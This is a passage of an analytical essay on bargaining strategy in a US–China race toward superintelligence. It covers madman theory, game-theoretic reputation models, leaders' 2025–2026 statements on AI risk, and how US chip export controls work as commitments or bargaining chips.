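Schelling similarly argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that many attributes of rationality are "strategic disabilities in certain conflict situations". Kahn suggested in 1962 that looking a little crazy might induce an adversary to stand down. His phrase "the rationality of irrationality" covers both pretending to be drunk and throwing out the wheel, which may be why people so often confuse them. Yet pretending to be drunk makes a driver less predictable, while throwing out the wheel makes him more so. The economist Sandeep Baliga, in Kellogg Insight, says that Schelling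 saw consistent behavior as a better deterrent than a reputation for unpredictability.

### Nixon's secret nuclear alert

Richard Nixon gave the tactic its usual name. In 1968 he told his adviser H. R. Haldeman, "I call it the Madman Theory, Bob", and explained that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war. Ellsberg doubts that Nixon took the idea from him.

In October 1969, Nixon secretly put some American nuclear forces on alert. Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, explain that he hoped to alarm the Soviets enough to make them press North Vietnam to negotiate. But he knew that the American public and America's allies would disapprove, so the alert used forces that could escape their notice, whether or not those forces had anything to do with Vietnam. Soviet policymakers later said they had noticed changes in the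 status of some American forces but had no idea why, and Moscow's position on Vietnam stayed the same.

The alert was still dangerous. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, had to relax some of its peacetime safety rules, and a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons came close to an accident. Nixon had raised the actual risk of disaster without giving the Soviets a reason to do what he wanted.

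Even a clearer signal might have failed, because the Soviets knew Nixon as a shrewd politician. One Soviet official remarked that Nixon regularly used alerts and leaks to exaggerate his intentions. The episode is therefore evidence that madness is hard to fake, but it is little help in predicting how a rival would treat a leader it really believed to be mad. The alert may not even have been a test of the tactic, since Nixon may have ordered it to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China.

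### Why rational players imitate obstinate ones

If a few leaders really are obstinate and a rival can't tell which, rational leaders can benefit from the doubt. They may not need to act obstinate convincingly.

Suppose that 2% of the rivals a government might face are truly obstinate and always press on, while the other 98% are rational. If a rational rival presses on with probability *x*, the overall chance that the rival presses on reaches the government's critical risk of 10% when

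$$0.02 + 0.98x = 0.10$$

which gives an *x* of about 8.2%. Without any obstinate rivals, a rational one would have to press on 10% of the time. If more than 10% of rivals were obstinate, the government should yield to all of them, and a rational rival could press on every time without danger.

These figures apply when both sides choose at once. If the rival presses on first and can still swerve, the government may learn from that move. If every rational rival pressed on, the government would learn nothing, so it would still put the chance of obstinacy at 2% and resist. But if rational rivals pressed on only about 9% of the time, about 11% of all rivals would do so, including the 2% who are obstinate. The chance that a rival who pressed on was obstinate would then be about 18%, just enough to make yielding reasonable. Imitating obstinacy therefore works only if rational rivals do it fairly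 rarely.

The effect can be much larger when a player faces a series of opponents. In a puzzle the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978, a chain store has branches in 20 towns, and a competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open a shop. The payoffs in each town are as follows.

| | Chain store | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Competitor enters, and the store accepts it | 2 | 2 |
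| Competitor enters, and the store starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

In the last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it would accept a competitor, and the competitor enters. Fighting in the 19th town can't change that, so the store would accept a competitor there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the store never fights, even though a reputation for fighting would seem very useful to it.

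In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, showed that a small doubt about whether the store is rational is enough to overturn this conclusion. Suppose the competitors think there is one chance in 1,000 that the store likes price wars and will always fight. If a rational store accepted a competitor in an early town, it would reveal that it was rational and all the later competitors would enter, so it is better off being ready to fight. With Selten's payoffs, a competitor enters only if it thinks a price war is less than 50% likely. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, it stays out if the chance that the store likes price wars is above (1/2)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of towns left, including its own. One in 1,000 is above (1/2)¹⁰ but below (1/2)⁹, so the first 11 competitors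 stay out.

The United States and China face each other in many disputes, and each may draw lessons from one for the next. But a crisis over superintelligence could resemble the last town. If the winner might dominate everyone afterward, neither side would have much reason to protect its reputation, and each would know this about the other.

Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) applies the idea to two sides dividing something valuable, each of which may be obstinate. An obstinate side demands a fixed share and never accepts less. A rational side makes the same demand and waits for the other to give in. Delay makes an agreement worth less to both, so rational sides give in as time passes, and a side that still holds out looks more and more likely to be obstinate.

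Suppose both sides are equally patient and each demands 60% of the total, but A has a 2% chance of being obstinate and B only 1%. In the model, B gives in at once half the time. A can expect about 50% and B 40%, and delay uses up most of the remainder. The result would be the same if the chances were 0.02% and 0.01%, because only their ratio matters when the sides are otherwise equal. If both chances were 2%, neither side would gain anything from its reputation, and each could expect 40%.

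Holding out hurts players in this model by delaying agreement, so the model fits a long dispute over trade or chips better than a crisis in which holding out could start a war. The model also defines obstinacy very narrowly. McManus raises the same objection to Avidit Acharya and Edoardo Grillo's *War with Crazy Types* (2015), which finds that a rational leader can sometimes get a better bargain by pretending to be crazy. Crazy players in that model make unreasonable offers and always choose the most aggressive option, but real leaders can seem mad in other ways.

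### Leaders with a name for madness

McManus sorts leaders by how their opponents expected them to make decisions. Some seemed to calculate rationally in pursuit of extreme goals, while others seemed to act on emotion without weighing the consequences. Either trait could apply to everything or only to certain issues or provocations. McManus predicts a different effect for each combination and illustrates each with one case.

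| | Extreme goals | Acting without weighing consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **On certain issues or when provoked** | Helpful: Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938 | Potentially helpful: Khrushchev over Berlin, 1958–59 |
| **In everything** | Harmful: Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush | Harmful: Muammar Qaddafi against Ronald Reagan |

British prime minister Neville Chamberlain called Hitler "half mad" shortly before the two met in September 1938. Chamberlain was certain that refusing him the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, would mean war. Hitler also said it was his last territorial demand in Europe, and Chamberlain at least hoped this was true. The threat worked because it came with a promise that seemed believable, though Hitler broke it within six months.

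Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept new terms for Berlin. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had described him as emotional, often drunk and likely to act irrationally. Seitz and Talmadge treat the episode as a failure, because Western leaders decided that his rages were for show and he eventually dropped the ultimatum. McManus finds more evidence of fear in the records. British officials were worried enough to consider recognizing East Germany, while President Eisenhower thought that backing down would damage America's position too much. Khrushchev's reputation seems to have swayed only the British, who were less resolved than the Americans.

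Saddam Hussein and Qaddafi gained nothing from seeming mad. Officials under Bush concluded that Saddam would always want more, and officials under Reagan concluded that nothing they did would reliably influence Qaddafi. The United States bombed a compound containing Qaddafi's home in 1986 and invaded Iraq in 2003. But as McManus acknowledges, the United States was far stronger than Iraq or Libya. It could not treat a nuclear-armed China the same way.

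Four cases can only illustrate a theory, so McManus also ran a statistical test, using news reports to measure the strength of each leader's reputation for madness. The corrected results in *Crazy Like a Fox* (McManus 2020) draw on 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders and 759 military disputes. Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were more likely to be challenged militarily, which is the opposite of deterrence. This finding held in nearly all of her alternative tests. When such leaders started a dispute, their targets were also more likely to respond with military action. That result is much less secure, because it rests on about 14 disputes and disappears if the measure of reputation is averaged over five or ten years.

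Some leaders did seem to benefit. Targets were less likely to respond to a leader who seemed only slightly mad and whose country held less than about 40% of the pair's combined military capabilities. If two great powers were roughly equal in strength, neither would fall below that share. The data also can't fully separate cause from effect, since governments and newspapers may call a leader mad because they already expect conflict with him.

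Experiments avoid that problem by assigning the leader a reputation. *Madman or Mad Genius* (Schwartz 2023) reports five survey experiments that support the madman theory more clearly than most previous research, because seeming mad gave a leader some advantage over foreign adversaries. But the advantage was limited, and seeming mad did the leader significant harm at home. A rival that expects voters or colleagues to restrain a leader has less reason to fear him, so the harm at home could cancel the foreign gains.

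Recent writing on Donald Trump is mostly skeptical. *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2025) argues that the administration's policy of "strategic uncertainty" is unlikely to produce better deals. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that Nixon's threats stood out because the American government normally seemed orderly, whereas constant threats on social media can become easy to ignore. This agrees with the arithmetic of imitation, in which pressing on is weaker evidence of irrationality the more often rational players do it. Trump has also reportedly called himself a "crazy guy", and a leader who advertises the tactic gives rivals a reason to think it is an act. Both pieces are arguments about one president, however, and neither reports an experiment.

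### The madman's promise to stop

A leader who gets past all these obstacles and convinces his rival that he is mad then faces a severe form of the assurance dilemma. The traits that make his threats believable also make his promises hard to believe.

The 18% threshold for yielding holds only if yielding brings safety. If the leader is half as likely to attack after compliance as after defiance, the threshold rises to about 31%. If he is four-fifths as likely, it rises to about 53%. A leader can therefore become more frightening but less persuasive if he also seems more likely to attack after compliance.

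Yielding may also leave the rival weaker when the next demand comes. Seitz and Talmadge think this helps explain why Trump's threats in his first term didn't persuade North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. Kim Jong Un had no reason to believe his government would be safe without them. Iran had a more specific reason for doubt, because Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement while inspectors were certifying that Iran had complied with it. Seitz and Talmadge admit that North Korea was never likely to disarm under any president, so its refusal is weaker evidence than Iran's experience.

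A government that stopped a superintelligence project under threat would give up technology that might have protected it from later demands. If the threat came from an erratic leader, the government might reasonably hide the project or speed it up instead.

McManus's results suggest a narrower tactic, in which a government refuses to compromise over a rival's monopoly on superintelligence but otherwise behaves normally and keeps its agreements. It would hardly need to seem mad, because a fear of permanent domination is easy to believe.

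## Professed indifference to AI catastrophe as a bargaining posture

A leader who insists that racing is safe can seem certain to race without seeming mad. This tactic was harder to use with nuclear weapons. In 1957, Mao Zedong told communist leaders in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity but would leave the other half in a socialist world. He could hardly deny that the bombs would kill people, so he had to claim that the deaths didn't trouble him. Experts disagree, however, about how dangerous advanced AI is, and Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of its capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. A leader who dismisses the danger may therefore seem sane, and a rival can't easily prove that he is pretending.

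### How a low estimate of the danger works as a threat

Suppose that each side would lose 1,000 in an AI catastrophe, and that a race between them has a 10% chance of causing one. The expected loss is 100, which gives the −100 for a collision in the table for chicken. Now suppose B believes that A puts the chance at only 0.5%. B then thinks A values a collision at −5, which is better than the −10 from yielding, so B expects A to race whatever B does. B still puts the chance at 10%, so it yields and takes −10 rather than −100.

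Less extreme claims help too, because they raise the critical risk that A appears to have.

| Chance of catastrophe, in A's apparent view | Apparent value of a collision to A | A's apparent critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −100 | 10% |
| 5% | −50 | 20% |
| 2% | −20 | 50% |
| 1% | −10 | 100% |
| 0.5% | −5 | None; A always races |

B doesn't have to be sure that A is truly indifferent to catastrophe. If A is already racing, and would back down under pressure if it were only pretending, B should yield once it sees more than about an 18% chance that A is sincere. If B refuses to yield, a pretender can still stop and lose only 10. But pretending risks so little that any leader could do it, so B needs evidence beyond A's words.

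The tactic also depends on B's own fear of a catastrophe. If A's speeches convinced B that the chance of one really was 0.5%, B would race too. A therefore has to convince B that A thinks AI is safe while B goes on believing it is dangerous.

The posture also works only if yielding protects B enough to be better than racing. If A racing alone had a 9.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, B's payoff would be −105 from yielding and −100 from racing, so B would race even if it fully believed that A was indifferent to catastrophe.

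### When both sides dismiss the danger

If both governments sincerely put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5%, both race. Each would still prefer mutual restraint (worth 0) to a race (worth −5 by its own estimate), but neither can threaten the other with a catastrophe that the other doesn't fear. If the chance is really 10%, each loses 100 on average.

A pretender gains nothing against a sincerely indifferent rival. The rival will race anyway, and the pretender, who knows the danger, should hold back.

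With two pretenders, both of whom really put the chance at 10%, the result depends on what each thinks the other believes.

| What the two pretenders believe | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Each thinks the other is sincere | Both hold back, for 0 each |
| Only one is fooled, and the other knows it | The fooled side gets −10 and the other +10 |
| Each sees through the other but thinks its own act has worked | Both race, for −100 each |
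| Each sees through the other, and both know it | Ordinary chicken, in which either might race |

The collision happens because A knows that B is afraid and thinks B has fallen for A's act. A therefore expects B to yield, and B expects the same of A. Seeing the other side race may not correct the mistake in time, since each can tell itself that the other will stop at the last moment. Mutual restraint between pretenders is also fragile, because once A sees B hold back, it learns that B was afraid all along, which tempts A to race.

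### What American leaders have said

On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He wanted governments to focus on the opportunities, and he gave no estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Donald Trump replied the next day that the United States was leading China, according to Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He was still open to some guardrails that day, Duster reported in *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026). On September 14, he wrote on social media that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax. ABC News' *Trump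 calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Trump's statements in November were milder. On November 9, Reuters published *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Ten days later, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He also said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports. Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* instead reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation, a narrower objection that would leave more room for American rules. On November 20, he said he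 and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs notes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

### What Chinese officials and Party journals have said

Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, according to the People's Daily article *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (Chen, 2026). Other officials have put less weight on the danger of losing control of AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on September 13 that focused mainly on how deepfakes and influence operations could undermine social stability, and secondarily on cyberthreats. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that the essay doesn't mention human extinction.

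On September 14, the same day as Trump's "hoax" posts, the Chinese foreign ministry criticized the warnings too. Asked about Amodei's essay, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The essay had also urged Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China, so Guo may have been objecting to the restrictions as much as to the warning.

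The starkest Chinese statement came on November 16 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

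The article doesn't call for slowing down. Qing Yuan wants safety red lines and emergency-response systems, but would begin international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The article also attacks repeated unilateral export controls. Qiushi's website ran the survival warning again in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) on November 27, eight days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. On December 1, People's Daily's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) called safety and controllability an increasingly important condition for developing AI well.

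These statements do little to signal indifference. In a game of chicken, a government that says it fears a collision tells its rival that it has a lot to lose. Beijing might still gain from such warnings if they helped bring about common rules that slowed the United States, which has the lead. The warnings might also reflect concern about domestic control. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) ties China's AI race to the need to preserve the Party's control, and Chen Yixin's emphasis on social stability fits that view.

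### Whether Trump's denial is a tactic

Some of the circumstances fit a bargaining tactic. Trump was due to meet Xi on September 24, ten days after the "hoax" posts, and he wrote that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI. But the posts came two days after Amodei's essay, which explains their timing at least as well. A president who sincerely thought AI was safe would also see no reason to slow down and let China catch up.

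Trump may not believe the warnings. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump has favored rapid AI development from the start and put AI doom in the same category as climate change and the Russia investigation. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) adds that he has dismissed warnings about climate change despite scientific evidence. He seems willing to reject expert warnings even without a contest with China.

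Domestic politics is another possible explanation. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and Basu thinks Trump sees the AI boom as his own and the safety campaign as an attempt to deny him his place in history. Trump's adviser David Sacks suggested that the alarm was a coordinated operation tied to the election season. ABC News reports that shares slipped on the morning of the posts because investors feared a slower build-out of AI. The milder remarks reported by Reuters came within a week of the midterm elections. However, Trump had been open to some guardrails the day before he called the danger a hoax, so his position may not have changed much.

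Trump may also have been serving industry interests, but if so, only those of part of the industry, which was divided. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, has called the risks overblown, and he took a call from Trump on stage on September 14. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI wanted a slower pace, and Trump mocked them for inviting regulation that could bankrupt them.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Neither Basu nor ABC News reports any sign that Trump privately expects a catastrophe, and without such evidence there is no good reason to call his denial feigned. A sincere denial could affect China's choices in the same way as a feigned one, as long as Beijing believed it. His real view would matter if China refused to yield, because he would then stop only if he had been pretending.

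### How to tell feigned from sincere indifference

The explanations predict different behavior, especially in private.

| Explanation | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Feigned indifference | Secret plans to shut down dangerous AI; private warnings to allies; denials that soften once China concedes something |
| Sincere disbelief | The same view in private; few precautions; the same words whether or not China is listening |
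| Domestic politics | Statements that follow polls and elections |
| Industry interests | Statements that follow the wishes of particular companies, even where these help China |

The public evidence on precautions doesn't settle whether Trump is feigning indifference to AI catastrophe. His Super Intelligence Force is supposed to assess the risks of AI. In his September posts, he took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government temporarily banned one of the company's models. A president feigning indifference might do all this, but so might one who worried about hackers and thought an AI takeover was a fantasy. Precautions specifically against losing control of AI would be stronger evidence that he is pretending.

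Private records would be even better evidence of whether the indifference is feigned. We know Nixon's madness was an act because of what he told Haldeman. No comparable remark about AI has become public.

Beijing may have to act before it knows whether Washington's indifference is sincere. Suppose it starts out thinking sincerity and pretence equally likely, then discovers a secret American shutdown plan, which it considers four times as likely to exist if Washington is pretending. That discovery would lower the chance of sincerity to 20%, still just above the 18% at which Beijing should yield. A second, independent discovery of the same kind would lower it to about 6%, and Beijing would no longer have reason to yield.

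### What the pose costs

The most convincing way for a state to show that it sees no danger is to drop safety rules, which increases the danger. If this raised the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race from 10% to 15%, a collision would be worth −150, and the pretender's true critical risk would fall from 10% to less than 7%. Even if the other side didn't race, dropping the rules could cancel the gain from winning, since one additional percentage point of catastrophe risk would mean an extra loss of 10.

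Governments also drop safety rules for reasons other than bargaining. ABC News reports that Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI oversight in 2025 and did not issue a fuller one of his own until June 2026, more than 16 months later. The report gives no indication that he did it to impress China. But people lose a rule's protection whatever the government's motive for removing it. Altman wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

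Officials may also come to believe the pose. A leader can't tell everyone who has to act on his words that he is pretending. Staff who hear that AI risk is a hoax may stop reporting warning signs, and agencies may replace doubters with people who agree. Soviet officials misled themselves in a similar way with their VRYAN program. The leader plans to stop pretending if the rival refuses to yield, but advisers who see no danger may not tell him when to stop, and a successor may not want to, in which case the pose would become an unintended commitment.

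Finally, the rival may prepare for a race instead of yielding. A government that expects its rival to race regardless has little reason to negotiate, particularly since a leader who seems to value a collision at only −5 would lose little if an agreement broke down. Such a government might build up its own AI program or prepare to sabotage its rival's. Beijing already has other grounds for expecting a race, since a commission that advises the U.S. Congress on China recommended in 2024 a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. If China is not yet racing to superintelligence, a show of indifference meant to make it yield could instead persuade it to start racing. Rendall and colleagues also warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear was unjustified.

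## US chip export controls as commitments and as bargaining chips

Export controls cost more to adopt than a remark about AI risk, which a leader can take back the next day. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia said the restrictions lowered its revenue forecast for one quarter of 2025 by $8 billion (Fortune, 2025).

An export control can't easily serve as both a commitment and a bargaining chip, because a commitment works only if nobody can trade it away. If Washington would lift a control in exchange for the right concession, Beijing has less reason to accept the control and more reason to look for that concession. The controls have some value whatever Beijing decides, since fewer chips mean less computing power for Chinese developers. But a government that wants to use the controls to influence China has to choose between the two roles,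 or at least decide which controls serve which role.

### How to tell which one a control is

Washington has reason to call every control permanent, even one it would trade away, so Beijing has to judge by other evidence. One clue is the control's legal form, since an agency can withdraw its own rule but needs Congress to change a law. Another is who can lift the control, because Beijing may need to persuade only one official. A stated condition for lifting it, such as ending a particular weapons program, would make the control a compellent threat with public terms. Without a stated condition, the control could be either a fixed policy or a bargaining chip with negotiable terms.

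If Beijing gave something in return for a past reversal, that reversal is evidence that Washington will bargain over chip controls. A government that drops a control because its own companies complained has shown that it can change its mind, but not that a rival can get controls lifted by offering concessions.

Being willing to trade away chip controls also invites threats. Suppose a chip control is worth 10 to the United States, and lifting it is worth 10 to China. China then restricts exports of a mineral, and as a result the United States loses 12 and China loses 3. If Washington can trade, it gives up the chip control to get the mineral back, because losing 10 is better than losing 12. China comes out ahead by at least 7. If Washington can't trade, China loses 3 and gains nothing, so it has no reason to impose the restriction, just as there was no reason to threaten the truck drivers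 who couldn't unlock their own trucks.

China might impose the restriction anyway, perhaps because it doubts that Washington can't trade the control away. The United States would then lose 12 and have nothing to offer. An untradable control is better than a certain loss of 10 only if the chance that China imposes the restriction is below about 83%.

### Two years of tightening

The first broad controls took effect in stages on October 7, 12 and 21, 2022. They required a license to export advanced computing chips to China and also covered chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which writes the Commerce Department's export rules, said it would review most applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. It justified the controls by citing China's military modernization, weapons programs and surveillance of its citizens, and offered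 Beijing no terms for lifting them.

The second round took effect on November 17, 2023. It changed how the rules measured chips and extended them to many more countries, because Chinese companies could buy chips through those countries. According to Nvidia, it covered the A800 and H800, which the company had designed for China to stay within the earlier limits. A third round took effect on December 2, 2024, though exporters had until December 31 to comply with many of its provisions. It added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. On December 3, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

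Up to this point the controls looked like a commitment. Washington had tightened them twice, loosened nothing important and not said what it would accept in exchange for easing them. But their legal form made the commitment much weaker than this record suggested. All three were interim final rules, which an agency can put into force first and revise after hearing from the public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defends this speed on the grounds that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. However, an agency with this power can usually remove a control almost as quickly as it imposed it.

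### The reversals of 2025

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a license to export advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, to any country. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training.) The rule took effect on January 13, but exporters didn't have to comply until May 15. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it, according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).

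This reversal shows how little an agency rule binds the next administration. A press release was enough to stop enforcement, and the bureau didn't formally remove most of the rule until November 2026. The reversal is poor evidence that Washington would trade the controls for concessions from Beijing, because the complaints had come from American companies and friendly governments, and the presumption of denial for China stayed in place.

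The H20 is a better test of whether Washington treats chip controls as commitments or as bargaining chips. Nvidia designed this weaker chip for China after the 2023 rule. In April 2025, Washington told the company it needed a license to sell the H20 there, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase obligations. In July, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licenses would be granted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then described the H20 restriction as a negotiating chip that Washington had used in trade talks with China in Geneva and London. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the reversal to a deal on Chinese magnets.

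The government began granting licenses in August and said it expected 15% or more of the revenue, but it never published a regulation requiring the payment. Fortune reported that Bessent was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

The 15% revenue share put a price on the control, but Nvidia would pay it, so the magnets were the only Chinese concession. Bessent and Lutnick had reason to make the reversal sound like shrewd bargaining, since the alternative explanation was that Nvidia had lobbied successfully. Still, officials rarely say openly that they have traded a national security control, and Beijing could take them at their word whatever their motives.

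### Rare earths and the truce

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in car motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment. On April 4, 2025, two days after Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Ford had to close a Chicago car factory for a week in May because it couldn't get enough magnets.

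The United States responded by creating new leverage. In late May, it told American companies to stop selling chip design software to China. It lifted that restriction in early July, as Chinese shipments of rare earths resumed. Because the restriction was only about five weeks old, the United States regained access to the minerals without giving up any leverage it had held in March.

The next, larger round began on September 29, when the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed companies. This affiliates rule covered thousands of additional firms. On October 9, China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over some foreign products that contained even tiny amounts of Chinese material. It also said it would review rare-earth sales for making advanced chips case by case. China's claim over foreign products resembled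 the long-standing US practice of applying chip rules to foreign products made with American technology.

Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, then met Xi Jinping in South Korea on October 30. According to the White House's summary of the deal, China would suspend the October controls and issue general licenses for rare earths and several other minerals. The United States would suspend the affiliates rule for a year from November 10, 2025.

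In the clearest case of a trade between the two governments, the United States and China each suspended an export control in return for the other's restraint. The deal also covered tariffs, port fees and soybeans, so nobody can say how much of China's concession was in return for the suspension of the US affiliates rule. Each side can still bring its controls back, and a one-year suspension lets a government bargain with the same control again.

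Before April 2025, Washington could tighten chip controls and expect a limited response. China then showed that it could stop American factories by withholding minerals. After that, every new control risked a shortage, which made American officials more willing to bargain. The new American restrictions also gave Beijing something to gain by releasing the minerals.

### The H200 and a buyer who hesitated

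On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the United States. He wrote that Xi had responded positively. An H200 has more than six times the performance of an H20 on the measure used in the export rules.

The change became official on January 15, 2026, when a new rule replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the main conditions are that exporters certify that US supply is sufficient, have a third party test the chips in the United States, and check their customers and who can use the chips remotely. None of these conditions requires the Chinese government to do anything. The United States collects the 25% through a tariff, which applies because the chips must enter the country for inspection on their way to China.

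The first licenses came in February, for small amounts. By its quarterly report in May, Nvidia had earned nothing from them and didn't know whether China would let the chips in. In August, Nvidia still assumed it would earn no revenue from selling AI computing hardware for data centers in China.

Beijing had been discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips for some time. After members of Congress proposed mandatory security features for exported chips, Chinese officials publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which Nvidia denied. In September 2025, China's antitrust regulator issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by selling them degraded products, although American rules required the degradation. The government also encouraged customers to buy Chinese chips and endorsed efficiency standards for data centers that could shut Nvidia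 out. Nvidia's revenue from the H20 under the 2025 licenses was only about $60 million.

Beijing may have refused the H200 for several reasons. It may have wanted to protect its own chipmakers, or feared that Washington would cut off supplies again once Chinese companies depended on them. It may have been holding out for Blackwell, Nvidia's more advanced generation of chips, or hoping that seeming uninterested would lower the price. Whatever the reason, the refusal limits Washington's ability to trade the H200 for concessions, because a bargaining chip has to be something the other side wants. In early 2026, Washington was offering the H200 without asking for a concession in return.

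### What the trades won and what they taught

The best case for trading is that Washington got valuable minerals in return for controls it could spare. It had imposed the software restriction and the affiliates rule only weeks before suspending them, and the H20 was a deliberately weakened chip. The January 2026 rule loosened controls on chips like the H200 but not on more advanced ones. The older controls on chipmaking equipment, which make it harder for China to produce its own advanced chips, stayed in place. If Washington had refused to trade, it might have kept every control, but US car factories might have shut for months.

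Critics can answer that Washington kept conceding more, allowing a weak chip in the summer of 2025 and a far stronger one by the winter. Beijing seems to have thought it could get still more. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted relief from the controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Each trade may have encouraged Beijing to prepare the next threat, as in the mineral example. If so, Beijing's concessions partly restored what Washington had lost through its own willingness to trade.

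The timing supports only part of this criticism. China restricted rare earths on April 4, before Washington restricted the H20, let alone released it. Beijing was responding to tariffs and didn't need an American reversal to learn the tactic. It may have learned from the later reversals that the tactic also worked on chip controls, and its bolder measures in October are consistent with this. But those measures came ten days after the affiliates rule, so ordinary retaliation would explain them about as well.

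Washington has therefore been willing to trade away lesser and newer controls. It is harder to judge whether it would trade away the Blackwell restrictions or the controls on chipmaking equipment, and the answer may differ from one president to the next. Beijing may also draw conclusions from this about American threats unrelated to chips.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could use chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centers in other countries. On November 15, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule against this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

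The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million on the rules' performance scale, or roughly 760 H200s. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't stay below the limit by splitting a customer's work among several sites. Data centers already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though it exempts many American companies there.

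Some lawmakers took the rule as a commitment. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar says America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." But Moolenaar doesn't decide who gets a license. The Commerce Department says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, so Bessent, who heads the Treasury and called the H20 restriction a negotiating chip, was involved in the new control.

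Domestic pressure may explain the remote access rule better than either commitment or bargaining does. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that spy allegations involving Nvidia had put the administration's handling of chip sales under scrutiny, and that documents showed it had approved very large sales to Chinese companies.

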